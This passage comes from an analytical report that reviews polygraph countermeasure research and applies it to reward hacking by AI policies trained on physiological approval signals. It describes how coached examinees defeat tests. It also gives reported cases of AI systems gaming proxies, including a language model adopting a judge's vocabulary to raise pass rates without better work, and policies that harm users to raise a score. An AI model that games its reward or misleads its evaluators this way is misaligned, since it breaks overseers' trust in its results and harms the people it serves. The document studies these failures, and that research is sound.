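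Older experiments on physical techniques also conflict. In 1962 Kubis reported that one muscular technique cut the rate of detection from 75% to 10%. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the technique had no effect when More repeated the experiment. Few of these experimenters checked whether the technique had produced the intended bodily response, so it is hard to tell whether More's participants carried it out less well or Kubis's result was a fluke.

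### When innocent people try

Innocent people also have a reason to try countermeasures, since the test sometimes wrongly classifies them as deceptive. In the 1988 study, no innocent participants reported trying any. In a 2001 study by Honts, Amato and Gordon, 46% of innocent participants had tried to make themselves look more truthful. They averaged −3.91, and scores below zero point toward deception. The innocent participants who tried nothing averaged 4.55, about one standard deviation higher.

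A countermeasure could plausibly backfire if the person using it doesn't know which questions are which. They may calm down during the comparison questions or strain during the relevant ones, and either would lower the score.

But the researchers did not decide who would use countermeasures. The innocent people who tried them may have been the most worried about the accusation, and that worry alone could have strengthened their responses to the relevant questions. Similarly, if the guilty people with the strongest responses to those questions were the most likely to improvise countermeasures, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

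A second study from the same laboratory did not find the harmful effect. In *Spontaneous Countermeasures During Polygraph Examinations*, Otter-Henderson and Honts (2001) had 80 people fill in a job application, half of them with false answers to two items. They then took a relevant-irrelevant test, an older format without comparison questions. Thirty percent of the truthful applicants and about 78% of the deceptive ones tried countermeasures, which had no significant effect in either group. It makes sense that countermeasures would do an innocent person less harm in a test that does not depend on comparison responses.

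### The concealed information test

Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) tested whether coaching helps people beat the concealed information test, which they call by an older name in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*. Forty people took part in a mock-crime experiment and could earn cash for appearing truthful. The researchers trained some of those who knew the details of the crime in either a physical or a mental countermeasure and told others nothing about the test. Both countermeasures reduced the test's accuracy, the physical one more than the mental one. In the 1994 experiment on the comparison question test, the two kinds had worked equally well.

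Mental countermeasures had already shown mixed effects in a 1991 study by the Israeli researchers Eitan Elaad and Gershon Ben-Shakhar. Mental effort directed at the true options made knowledge easier to detect from skin conductance, presumably because it strengthened the responses that revealed it, but mental activity throughout the test made detection harder. The National Research Council considered these effects relatively weak, and thought that a 1996 experiment by Ben-Shakhar and Dolev confirmed this.

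According to Ben-Shakhar, mental countermeasures significantly weakened detection by skin conductance in both of the 1996 experiments but had no effect on detection by respiration. This is a little surprising, because breathing is the one polygraph signal that people can change directly. A countermeasure meant to excite the sweat glands may do little to breathing. If so, a test that combines several signals would be harder to defeat than one that uses skin conductance alone, at least until examinees learn to alter the other signals too.

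More recent experiments had similar results. In *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, Elaad and Zvi (2019) describe an experiment in which countermeasures affected skin conductance more than heart rate or breathing, and affected eye movements and blinking even more. In all the earlier experiments they review, countermeasures weakened the signal of recognition, but guilty participants who used them still responded more strongly to the true options than innocent people did.

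Elaad and Zvi ran an experiment with 241 students, who played either a murderer or an innocent suspect. They invited 120 of the murderers to answer "yes" to as many false options as they liked, on the theory that extra lies would make the polygraph less accurate. These students did so 14 times on average. Another 41 murderers answered "no" to everything. The extra lies slightly reduced the difference between the true and false options in skin conductance and finger pulse, but not in respiration. With the extra lies, the accuracy index was 0.78 instead of 0.81 for skin conductance and 0.74 instead of 0.81 for finger pulse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

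Telling a few more lies aloud is a mild countermeasure, and the students reported only moderate excitement, so the result doesn't contradict the larger effects of coached techniques. The experiment has an advantage over the studies of improvisers because the researchers randomly chose who could use the countermeasure. Forty innocent students had the same opportunity, and their responses to the supposedly critical options stayed at chance level. They didn't know which options were true, so their extra lies fell on true and false options alike.

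Countermeasures can also work against tests that measure brain activity. Ben-Shakhar cites an fMRI experiment by Ganis and colleagues in which they reduced the accuracy of a concealed information test from 100% to 33%. Tests that use the P300, an electrical brain response to rare or significant stimuli, can be vulnerable too. Rosenfeld and colleagues redesigned the P300 test to separate the detail at issue from the item that examinees have to respond to. In several of their studies, the new version was highly resistant to physical and mental countermeasures. Ben-Shakhar wanted other laboratories to replicate this result before anyone relied on it, but it suggests that how a test is designed can matter as much as which signal it measures.

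### What the experiments leave open

The National Research Council had serious reservations about this research. All the studies used mock crimes, and the examiners in most of them were experimenters or research assistants. The participants had little to gain by passing or lose by failing. The Council thought countermeasures could work either better or worse for real suspects, who have a stronger reason to learn them but might respond to a real accusation too strongly to offset.

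It also raised the concern that most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues, and called for other laboratories to confirm it. The Israeli experiments provide some independent support, but they used the concealed information test and found smaller effects, so they don't settle whether half of coached liars can pass the comparison question test.

The coaching in these experiments was brief, and the most important gap is the lack of open research on highly motivated people with extensive training. The Council found none, though it thought classified work might exist, and it considered it reasonable to expect foreign intelligence services to prepare their agents for the test. The published studies did not show how long such training would take or how often it would succeed. Honts, Amato and Gordon concluded that hands-on training from an expert was the only demonstrated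 threat, and that organizations using the polygraph should ask how likely an examinee is to have had it. This is sensible advice for a police force, but it is less reassuring for an agency looking for spies, because they may well have had that training.

Researchers have also studied raising responses far more than lowering them. According to the National Research Council, people widely believe that physical and mental countermeasures cannot reduce the response to a relevant question, but it found no reports of anyone investigating this. The other evidence is indirect. Tranquilizers mostly failed, and so did people who tried to relax on their own, although they had no training and may have relaxed equally during every question. In the first Virginia experiment, the researchers also told the coached students to relax during the relevant questions but gave them no particular method for doing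 so.

The Council noted that people can bring many bodily responses under some conscious control, so basic physiology does not rule the strategy out. It mentioned biofeedback as an untested possibility. In biofeedback, a person watches a live display of a bodily signal while learning to change it, whereas the men in Rovner's study had only two charts to learn from.

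## Can altered responses be detected?

Polygraph examiners have traditionally believed that they can spot countermeasures by watching the examinee and reading the charts. Many also take an attempt as proof of guilt. Honts, Amato and Gordon, writing in the journal *Polygraph* (2001), give the example of a police examiner who testified at a 1999 trial in Ohio that people use countermeasures only to cover deception. If examiners could reliably recognize countermeasures, they could throw out the altered tests, and it would matter less that coached liars can shift their scores.

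### What examiners notice

Honts and Hodes tested this belief in their two Virginia experiments, reported in *Polygraph* (1983). After each test, the examiner judged whether the student had used a physical countermeasure. The examiner had the unusual advantage of knowing which techniques the coached students had learned and how many students had learned them. In the first experiment, half of the 48 students had used a countermeasure. The examiner, who watched the students and glanced at their charts, judged 58% of them correctly. A second examiner, who saw only the charts, judged about 56% correctly. The two agreed about whom to suspect only slightly more often than expected by chance.

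A third of the 57 students in the second experiment used countermeasures. The examiner correctly judged whether a student had used them in 63% of cases, but would have been correct in 67% by assuming that nobody had. After studying the charts for longer, the examiner was correct in 72% of cases but still missed almost half of the students who had used countermeasures.

The examiner recognized six of the seven coached students who failed the polygraph test as countermeasure users, but only one of the five who passed. The sample is small, but this difference may explain why working examiners are so confident. They mostly find out about clumsy attempts and rarely learn that someone who passed had altered the result.

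The National Research Council contrasts a more favorable 1987 study by Honts, Raskin and Kircher with five reports in which examiners did poorly. It calls the five "later work", although three of them appeared before 1987. Equipment probably explains the difference better than dates do. The title of the 1987 paper mentions electromyography, which records muscle activity. Abrams and Davidson (*Polygraph*, 1988) cite a 1985 report by the same three researchers in which muscle recordings revealed countermeasures in 90% of cases. If the favorable result came from such recordings, it does not show that examiners can detect countermeasures without them.

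Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) gave three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school the charts of 192 people, 130 of whom had improvised some kind of countermeasure, usually a mental one. The instructors rated how likely each person was to have used one, and their ratings were essentially uncorrelated with actual use (−0.01). The instructors also agreed poorly with one another. If a rating above the middle of the scale counts as an accusation, the three made 44 accusations in total, 21 of them against people innocent of the mock theft. Half of the participants were innocent, so being accused of countermeasures was almost unrelated to guilt.

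Failing to detect these particular countermeasures did little harm, because they had not helped the guilty participants. The false accusations would be more serious in practice, because some agencies treat a finding of countermeasures like a failed test.

Mental countermeasures are even harder to detect, since they may involve nothing an examiner can see. The National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can detect them, and Ben-Shakhar suggests that this may make them the most harmful kind. The Council also found no research on training examiners to recognize countermeasures or on whether each kind leaves its own pattern in the recordings, though it thought such patterns very likely exist. Until those patterns are identified, examiners have little to go on except unusual-looking charts.

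### Movement sensors

A sensor under the examinee's chair can pick up small shifts in weight. Stephenson and Barry, two Canadian police officers, tested one on 12 trainee examiners in a study that *Polygraph* reprinted in 1988. Each trainee made three movements when they chose, and 33 of the 36 movements affected the polygraph recording. Of those 33, the examiner noticed 9%, an observer whose only task was to watch noticed 36%, and the sensor registered 85%.

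Abrams and Davidson tested the same type of sensor on three people, who each made 23 movements on request. The researchers knew which movement to expect and when, but saw only 12% of the movements. Including those they could recognize from distortions in the polygraph recording, they detected 44%, while the sensor registered 92%.

A machine clearly does this better than a person, but neither study reports how often the sensor would have falsely flagged someone who was merely restless. Stephenson and Barry worked in an old wooden house, where the sensor also responded when the examiner shifted his weight on the floorboards. Neither study tested people who were trying to evade the sensor, and a sensor in a chair cannot detect purely mental countermeasures.

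### Why most people flagged in screening would be innocent

When spies are rare, even an excellent detector of countermeasures would flag mostly loyal employees. Suppose that all 10 spies among the 10,000 employees in this report's earlier example use countermeasures. Honts and Hodes concluded that examiners might miss about half of the people who use physical countermeasures and wrongly suspect about a third of innocent people. At those rates, the agency would flag 5 spies and about 3,330 loyal employees, so roughly 1 in 670 flagged people would be a spy.

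Suppose instead that the agency had a perfect detector, which flagged everyone who used a countermeasure and nobody else. If 5% of loyal employees used one, the agency would flag 10 spies and about 500 loyal employees. About 98% of the people it flagged would still be innocent of spying.

The 5% figure is hypothetical, but loyal employees have reasons to try countermeasures. The National Research Council mentions people who fear that nerves will make them fail, perhaps over some trivial misdeed, and people who don't want to risk a career on an imperfect test. Nobody knows how common they are. Some agency officials told the Council that countermeasures were becoming more frequent. If they are right, a flag would be even weaker evidence of spying, unless the number of spies rose as well.

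### What discarded records do to an accuracy figure

An examiner who suspects countermeasures may discard the record without calling the person guilty. This is fairer to the person, but it complicates any claim about the test's accuracy.

In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a Polish team gave 39 people two versions of the concealed information test, one with a polygraph and one with a camera that followed their gaze. Twenty of them had carried out a mock theft of exam questions. The gaze version showed four pictures at once, one of them of a detail from the theft, and a machine learning program classified each person by where and how long they looked. The gaze version was correct for 37 of the 39 people (95%), and the polygraph version for 30 of 34 (88%).

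The polygraph total is smaller because the team discarded five records, three from guilty participants and two from innocent ones. The paper gives three reasons: the expert could not reach a definite conclusion (abstract), the examiner saw physical countermeasures in the recordings (results), and the data quality was poor (discussion). These reasons may overlap, but countermeasures are part of what the test has to cope with, unlike an accident such as a loose electrode.

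The polygraph's accuracy depends on what one does with the five:

| Treatment of the five discarded records | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 of 34 | 88% |
| Count them as failures to reach a correct result | 30 of 39 | 77% |
| Call all five people guilty | 33 of 39 | 85% |
| Assume that scoring would have classified all five correctly | 35 of 39 | 90% |

The published 88% covers only people whose records looked clean. A police force would probably care more about the 77%, since it needs an answer about everyone it tests. Calling all five people guilty would have meant falsely accusing 4 of the 19 innocent participants, compared with 2 from the scored records alone.

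If a test is right about a share *a* of the records it scores, and examiners discard a share *e* of all records, the test gives a correct answer for *a*(1 − *e*) of the people tested. Here that is 0.88 × 0.87, or about 0.77. Examiners could raise the published accuracy by discarding more of the difficult cases.

The eye-tracking figure is probably too high, because the team tried three types of program with many settings on the same 39 people and reported the best result. The other two types were correct about 64% and 74% of the time. The gaze test also used more questions than the polygraph test, seven rather than four. The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the methods.

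They nevertheless list resistance to countermeasures as an advantage of eye-tracking, arguing that people have less conscious control over their gaze. This is premature, since people can certainly choose where to look. The guilty participants knew they should hide their knowledge, but nobody taught them how, and the team acknowledges that the method still needs testing on people who have been taught.

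### Recording several signals at once

Another approach is to check one signal against another. This could work, because in the two 1996 experiments on the concealed information test, mental countermeasures weakened detection by skin conductance but not by respiration. The respiration measure was the length of the line that the breathing record traces over several seconds, which is shorter when breathing is slower or shallower. Elaad and Zvi describe an experiment in which physical countermeasures also weakened the skin conductance measure but did not affect the respiration measure.

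Japanese police rely on this difference. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that about 100 examiners in Japan conduct some 5,000 of these tests a year. Since 2003 their equipment has recorded skin conductance, heart rate, finger pulse and breathing together, partly so that a countermeasure against one signal is less likely to change the conclusion. Examiners also watch for movements and sighs, and tell the examinee to stop.

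Breathing, the signal that held up, is less sensitive than skin conductance. Matsuda and colleagues cite data on 113 test questions from real Japanese investigations in which the examinees knew the answers. A statistical test on skin conductance alone detected that knowledge for 52.5% of the questions, compared with 38.1% for breathing. An examiner who relied only on breathing would therefore miss more people who used no countermeasures than one who used skin conductance.

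Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, found a similar split between two brain responses. They assigned 90 people to three groups of 30: an innocent group, a guilty group that had stolen a ring, and a guilty group that had also learned a mental countermeasure. Participants wore scalp electrodes and saw the names of the ring and five other objects 60 times each. Each time, they pressed a button to say whether they recognized the object, and the guilty participants denied recognizing the ring. A few seconds later, a number on the screen showed whether the machine had classified their answer as truthful. Participants did not know that this result was random for the ring and the objects unrelated to the theft.

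The researchers measured the P300 response twice, once after the name of the object and once after the verdict. They expected the first response to reflect recognition and the second to reflect how much the person wanted to hide their knowledge. The countermeasure made some of the unrelated objects more meaningful, so it should have disturbed only the first response.

| Accuracy index | No countermeasure | Mental countermeasure |
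|---|---|---|
| Response to the object | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Response to the verdict | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All measures combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The combined index also includes an earlier response to the verdict, which was a weak indicator in both groups (0.70 and 0.69).

The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each group had usable data from only 29 people, so the margins of error are wide. Zheng and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data, and treated a factor of 3 as the minimum for moderate support. The factor was 2.4 for the hypothesis that the countermeasure weakened the first response and 1.6 for the hypothesis that it left the second unchanged. Theirs was the first study of this question, and it tested only one countermeasure.

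Under countermeasures, the combined measure did worse than the response to the verdict alone. A simple calculation shows how averaging can do this. Suppose that two signals vary independently, and that guilty and innocent people differ by *d*₁ standard deviations on one and *d*₂ on the other. With normal curves, the accuracy index of their average is

Φ((*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2)

If skin conductance has a *d* of 1.5 and breathing a *d* of 1.0, their average has an index of 0.89, better than either signal alone. If a countermeasure then removes the difference in skin conductance, the index of the average falls to 0.69. This is lower than the 0.76 for breathing alone, because the average now includes a signal that is only noise.

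The examiner would do better to drop the damaged signal, but would need to know which one it is. Disagreement between signals is a clue, although some people's signals disagree naturally. Matsuda and colleagues mention a study in which about one person in four showed no skin response to stimuli that normally produce one. They also mention a real suspect whose knowledge showed consistently only in breathing. Discarding everyone whose signals disagree would bring back the problem of false suspicion.

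Rosenfeld's redesigned P300 test has also lost some accuracy under countermeasures. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) reports that it missed fewer than 20% of guilty people trained in a new strategy, compared with the error rates below 10% often reported for tests of this type. Slower responses had previously exposed people using countermeasures, but the new strategy did not produce this slowing.

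Reaction time was a useful check until people found a way to use countermeasures without slowing down. The other checks have not been tested against people trying to defeat them. The people in the movement studies had no reason to hide their movements from the sensor, and Zheng and colleagues did not ask anyone to alter their response to the verdict. Breathing probably remained informative in the 1996 experiments only because the participants were not trying to change it. These results therefore support using a second signal to check the first while nobody is trying to alter the second, but they cannot show how long the second would remain informative if someone tried to alter it or if a machine's reward included it.

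## Which findings carry over when a machine acts on someone else's body?

A polygraph examinee alters their own body, while a policy trained on a physiological approval signal can only act on the observer's. Some observers might alter their own signals to influence the system, and they would resemble polygraph examinees much more closely than the policy does.

| | Polygraph examinee | Trained policy | Viewer who steers the system |
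|---|---|---|---|
| Whose body changes | The examinee's own | The observer's | The viewer's own |
| Means | Muscles, breathing, thoughts | What the policy shows or does | Muscles, breathing, thoughts |
| Purpose | To pass the test | None needed | To get different content |
| Attempts | A few questions, repeated a few times | Possibly thousands | Possibly thousands |
| Feedback | Usually only the verdict | A score after every action | Changes in what the system shows |

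An examinee needs a reason to use a countermeasure and some idea of which responses to change. Training can produce a countermeasure in a policy without either, because it makes whatever preceded a high score more frequent. Wahi (2026) makes this point about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where an automated process revised a model's written instructions and a second model judged the results. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

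*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that the gap between a proxy and the goal widens as optimization gets stronger, and that the gap comes from the proxy rather than from anyone's intent. A machine's lack of intent to deceive is therefore no reason to trust the readings it produces more than an examinee's. Lacking that intent may still slow the machine down, because it has to find a working technique by trial and error, whereas a coached examinee starts with one.

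### A signal that correlates 0.98 with quality

Suppose that a viewer's signal depends on two properties of a video:

signal = quality + 2 × stimulation

Stimulation here means anything that excites the viewer without making the video better, such as a sudden noise. Across ordinary videos, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and stimulation varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The correlation between signal and quality is then

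1 / √(1 + 2² × 0.1²) = 1 / √1.04 ≈ 0.98

Few designers would reject a proxy this good. But suppose that the policy can divide one unit of effort between quality and stimulation, and that effort adds the same amount to either. If a share *q* goes to quality, the signal is

*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*

The signal is highest when *q* is zero, so training favors putting all the effort into stimulation. This produces a signal of 2 and no quality, whereas putting all the effort into quality would produce a signal of only 1.

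The correlation is high because ordinary videos hardly differ in stimulation, but that does not limit how much stimulation a policy can add. Training favors whichever of quality or stimulation raises the signal more per unit of effort. If the multiplier were 0.9 instead of 2, and stimulation varied as much as quality, the correlation would be only 0.74, but training would favor putting all the effort into quality. The signal with the weaker correlation would therefore be the better reward.

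The all-or-nothing result depends on effort having no diminishing returns. If quality and stimulation grow with the square root of the effort spent on each, the signal is highest when 20% of the effort goes to quality. The video then has 0.45 units of quality instead of 1, which is still a large loss.

A policy that can only choose among existing videos is much safer. Suppose it picks the video with the highest signal from 1,000 ordinary ones, and that quality and stimulation both follow bell-shaped curves. Its pick will average 3.18 standard deviations above the mean quality, compared with 3.24 for the best video. A designer who tested the signal this way would find almost nothing wrong with it.

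Even this safety disappears if a few videos are extreme. If one video in 1,000 has a stimulation of 5, the correlation is still about 0.94, but about 63% of random libraries of 1,000 videos would contain at least one extreme video. In those libraries, the system would pick an extreme video even though its quality is only average.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this collapse can happen.

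In the regressional variant, choosing the highest readings also selects for noise that raised them. This happens with any imperfect measure, and it explains the small loss from 3.24 to 3.18. In the extremal variant, optimization moves into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. For example, mild excitement might accompany enjoyment, while only fear produces the highest readings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this variant harder to anticipate, because a system's behavior can change sharply with little warning.

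The causal variant occurs when someone intervenes and breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as a polygraph examinee does by using countermeasures.

The policy that puts all its effort into stimulation best fits a kind of adversarial case that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In the formal version, an incentive leads an agent to raise the measure through a cause that had previously been constant or unobserved. Stimulation was nearly constant in ordinary videos, so the designer had little chance of noticing its effect. The policy also differs from an examinee because its conflict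 with the designer comes entirely from the reward the designer chose.

The extreme videos illustrate a result from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). The paper proves that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A merely loud video would be an example of the weak form. If the noise also made the video worse, as the screaming faces do, it would be an example of the strong form.

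*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar case in which a system has three possible outputs. It produces two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is weighted 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, which gives the rare output the highest reward. Because that output is rare, reward and acceptability still correlate positively before training. Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimization, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two common outputs earned equal rewards, the rare one would make up half of all outputs once its reward advantage reached λ × ln 49, or about 3.9λ, so weak optimization might leave the problem almost unnoticeable.

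### Paying for rises but not for falls

Suppose a viewer's signal rises from 0 to 5, falls back to 0 and rises to 5 again. If the system gains reward for rises and loses none for falls, it receives 5 + 5 = 10. If it also loses reward for falls, it receives 5 − 5 + 5 = 5, the same as for a single rise. Rewarding only rises therefore gives the system an incentive to disturb the viewer, let them recover and disturb them again.

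Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each step, earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. One step forward and one back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

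The remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the following bonus when the system moves from state *s* to state *s*′:

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. With this bonus, the bicycle loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Over a long series of steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state. The policies that were best without the bonus are therefore still best with it.

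A video system could easily violate the theorem's conditions. The discount factor in the bonus, for example, has to match the one used in training. If γ is 0.9 and the designer simply subtracts falls from rises, a rise of 5 followed by a fall of 5 gives a total bonus of 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, so the system still gets a small reward for each disturbance. With the correct formula, the total is 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

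Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must eventually reach a final state where it can receive no more reward, and that state must have the same potential whatever happened before. The viewer's signal in the example ends at 5, so subtracting falls in the signal still rewards the system for leaving the viewer excited at the end. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the session would remove this reward. The potential must also depend only on the state, which here has to include the viewer's reading. The original theorem assumed that potentials do not change over time. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that do.

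More importantly, the bonus must be added to a reward that already expresses the right goal. On its own, the corrected bonus adds up to the same total whatever the system shows, so every policy scores the same. The designer could use skin conductance this way to speed up learning from the viewer's ratings, but not to replace them.

### Viewers who alter their own signal

A viewer who discovers that the system responds to skin conductance could tense a muscle during the videos they like. This is an ordinary countermeasure, so the polygraph findings apply to it directly. The National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter every bodily signal a polygraph measures. The evidence that people can raise these responses is much better than the evidence that they can lower them, so a viewer would probably find it easier to ask for more of something than for less.

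If a viewer controlled the signal deliberately, that would not be reward hacking by the policy. It might even improve the system, since a deliberate signal could follow the viewer's wishes better than an involuntary one. The results would be worse if the viewer had another aim, such as finishing a paid rating session quickly. In either case, a designer who assumed the signal was involuntary would misinterpret it.

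People also do not give rewards the way most learning algorithms assume. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. For 36 of the 39, the responses to a six-step loop along the path, through the garden and back to the start added up to a positive total, so a dog that only maximized reward could have repeated the loop forever.

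In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them rewarded the loop overall. Many reduced their rewards as the dog improved, which explains part of the difference. The participants seem to have meant their rewards as comments on whether a step was correct. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) found the same strong tendency when people taught actual learning algorithms.

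A viewer could create such a loop by tensing a muscle each time the system switches from horror to comedy. The viewer means "that's better", but the system gets the most reward by returning to horror so that it can switch again. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* describes another mismatch, in which people training a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it should do next. If a viewer did this, the system would credit the previous video. People in these experiments chose their feedback openly, so the experiments do not show how often viewers would try to steer a system with their bodies.

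### Five predictions

Polygraph research suggests five predictions about a policy trained on a physiological approval signal.

| Prediction | Support from polygraph research |
|---|---|
| Training will favor causes of the signal that are unrelated to quality | Strong that such causes exist, weak that a learner finds them unaided |
| Measuring the reward against a baseline will lead to manipulation of the baseline | Fairly strong |
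| Practice with feedback will matter more than knowledge of the measure | Weak |
| Validity measured before optimization will overstate validity afterward | Fairly strong on direction, none on size |
| Optimization will affect the signals unequally until the reward includes them all | Moderate on inequality, none on what happens when the reward includes them all |

It is easy to find causes of a physiological signal that are unrelated to what it is meant to measure, such as pain, muscle tension and fear of a false accusation. But examinees who improvised countermeasures mostly failed, and those who succeeded had usually learned a technique from a coach. A policy has no coach, so whether it would do better than the improvisers depends on how much its many attempts make up for that. The prediction that the policy will learn to raise the signal without raising approval would be wrong if viewers'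 independent ratings kept rising with the signal throughout training.

The prediction about baselines has the closest parallel in the polygraph experiments. Coached examinees passed by strengthening their responses to the comparison questions, which serve as the baseline for their responses to the relevant questions. The video system subtracts the reading taken just before each video, so a policy could score higher by putting a dull clip before a lively one. The policy would have to lower the baseline, and there is little polygraph evidence for that, but it might only need to wait for an earlier response to fade.

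Two experiments suggest that knowing about the test does little by itself to help people beat it. Information about the test did not help the guilty men in Rovner's experiment. In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, some of the 40 participants had a book about the test and possible countermeasures for a week, but this made no difference to the test's validity. Each of the four groups had only 10 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

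There is much less evidence that practice with feedback helps. It comes mainly from the three guilty men who passed after practice tests in Rovner's experiment. *Effects of Information and Practice on Detection of Deception* (Rovner, Raskin and Kircher, 1978) describes the same number of men and the same theft of a ring, so it is probably an earlier report of that experiment and not a replication. The coached examinees in other studies rehearsed a technique without watching their own readings. Biofeedback would be a better comparison with machine learning, but the National Research Council mentions it only as a possible future countermeasure.

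Both machine learning experiments and the success of coached liars support the prediction about validity. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested proxies in five simulated tasks, including traffic control, insulin dosing and language model training. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under ordinary behavior. When they trained policies on the proxies without restraint, the true reward fell below its ordinary level in all five tasks.

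In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed and the aim was a short total commute. The trained policy used automated cars to block highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps unable to move. Human drivers almost never do this, so the original correlation between speed and commute time did not account for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high reward goes with real quality early in training but not after strong optimization produces unfamiliar outputs.

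A proxy does not always lose its validity under optimization. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is always numerically wrong but ranks every option correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing departures from ordinary behavior let policies earn more true reward than ordinary behavior does in all five tasks. However, they reported the results for the best penalty strength, and choosing it that way requires knowing the true reward.

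In the insulin task, penalizing unusual patient states worked better than penalizing unusual individual doses. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost normal, but it drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A video system might similarly need a limit on the viewer's overall state, since a series of slightly tense videos could together make the viewer miserable.

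Mental countermeasures mostly changed skin conductance in several experiments, but cardiovascular measures changed most in the largest experiment on coached liars. These results support expecting optimization to affect some signals more than others, but they don't show which ones. If skin conductance rose sharply during training while breathing and ratings stayed the same, the designer would have a useful warning. That warning might disappear if the reward also included breathing.

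### Objections to the comparison

A viewer can notice what is happening and object. Polygraph examiners often miss countermeasures, but viewers don't need to interpret a chart to know that they hate the screaming faces. The examiners' failures are therefore poor evidence that a policy's manipulation would go unnoticed. Viewers can also leave, which reduces the total reward. If the screaming faces raise skin conductance by 0.8 microsiemens per video but drive the viewer away after 5 videos, the total is 4.0. If comedy raises it by only 0.3 per video but keeps the viewer for 20 videos, the total is 6.0, so training on the total would favor comedy.

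This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the screaming policy, but it does not protect viewers from everything they would dislike. Training would still favor the most stimulation a viewer will tolerate without leaving. Viewers may not notice a gradual change, and they can't compare their evening with the one a better policy would have given them. Complaints affect the policy only if the reward includes them or someone acts on them.

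A policy also has less direct control over a viewer's body than an examinee has over their own muscles, because it can only show content, and responses to content vary between people and weaken with repetition. But many attempts can compensate for weak control. Suppose that screams raise the reading by 0.8 on average and comedy raises it by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 between viewings. After 4 viewings of each, the difference of 0.5 is smaller than its standard error of 0.71. After 200 of each, the standard error is 0.1 and the difference is obvious. An examinee answering a few questions could not learn from such a noisy signal, but a training process could, as long as the viewer's responses did not fade too quickly. Experiments with agents rewarded for arousal can test this more directly than polygraph research can.

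The objection that the experiments used mock crimes is right about effect sizes, which may not apply even to real polygraph examinations. Most of the studies also focused on whether people passed, so they provide few estimates of how far any particular signal can move. We therefore can't use the finding that about half of coached liars pass to estimate how often a trained policy would produce a false sign of approval.

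## Do bodily and brain responses predict what people choose?

Polygraph research is about lying, so it can't show how well bodily and brain signals follow what people like. Neuromarketing studies come closer by recording a few dozen people's responses to advertisements, film trailers or products, and checking whether those responses match the same people's ratings or the behavior of the wider public.

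### What neuromarketing firms sell

The industry calls heart rate, breathing and skin conductance "biometrics". *Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011) describes eight firms whose methods included biometrics, EEG, fMRI, facial muscle recordings and the coding of facial expressions. The argument for buying such measurements is that people describe their own emotions badly, so surveys miss much of what makes an advertisement work. Some sensors also give a reading for each second of a commercial, which helps advertisers edit it.

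Many firms use a proprietary formula to combine the readings into a composite score. Clients who can't see the formula can't check the judgments that went into it. Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness*, say that firms have encouraged clients to consider these measures more reliable than traditional ones because they are biological. That doesn't follow, because polygraph measures are biological too, and the main doubt about them is what the responses mean.

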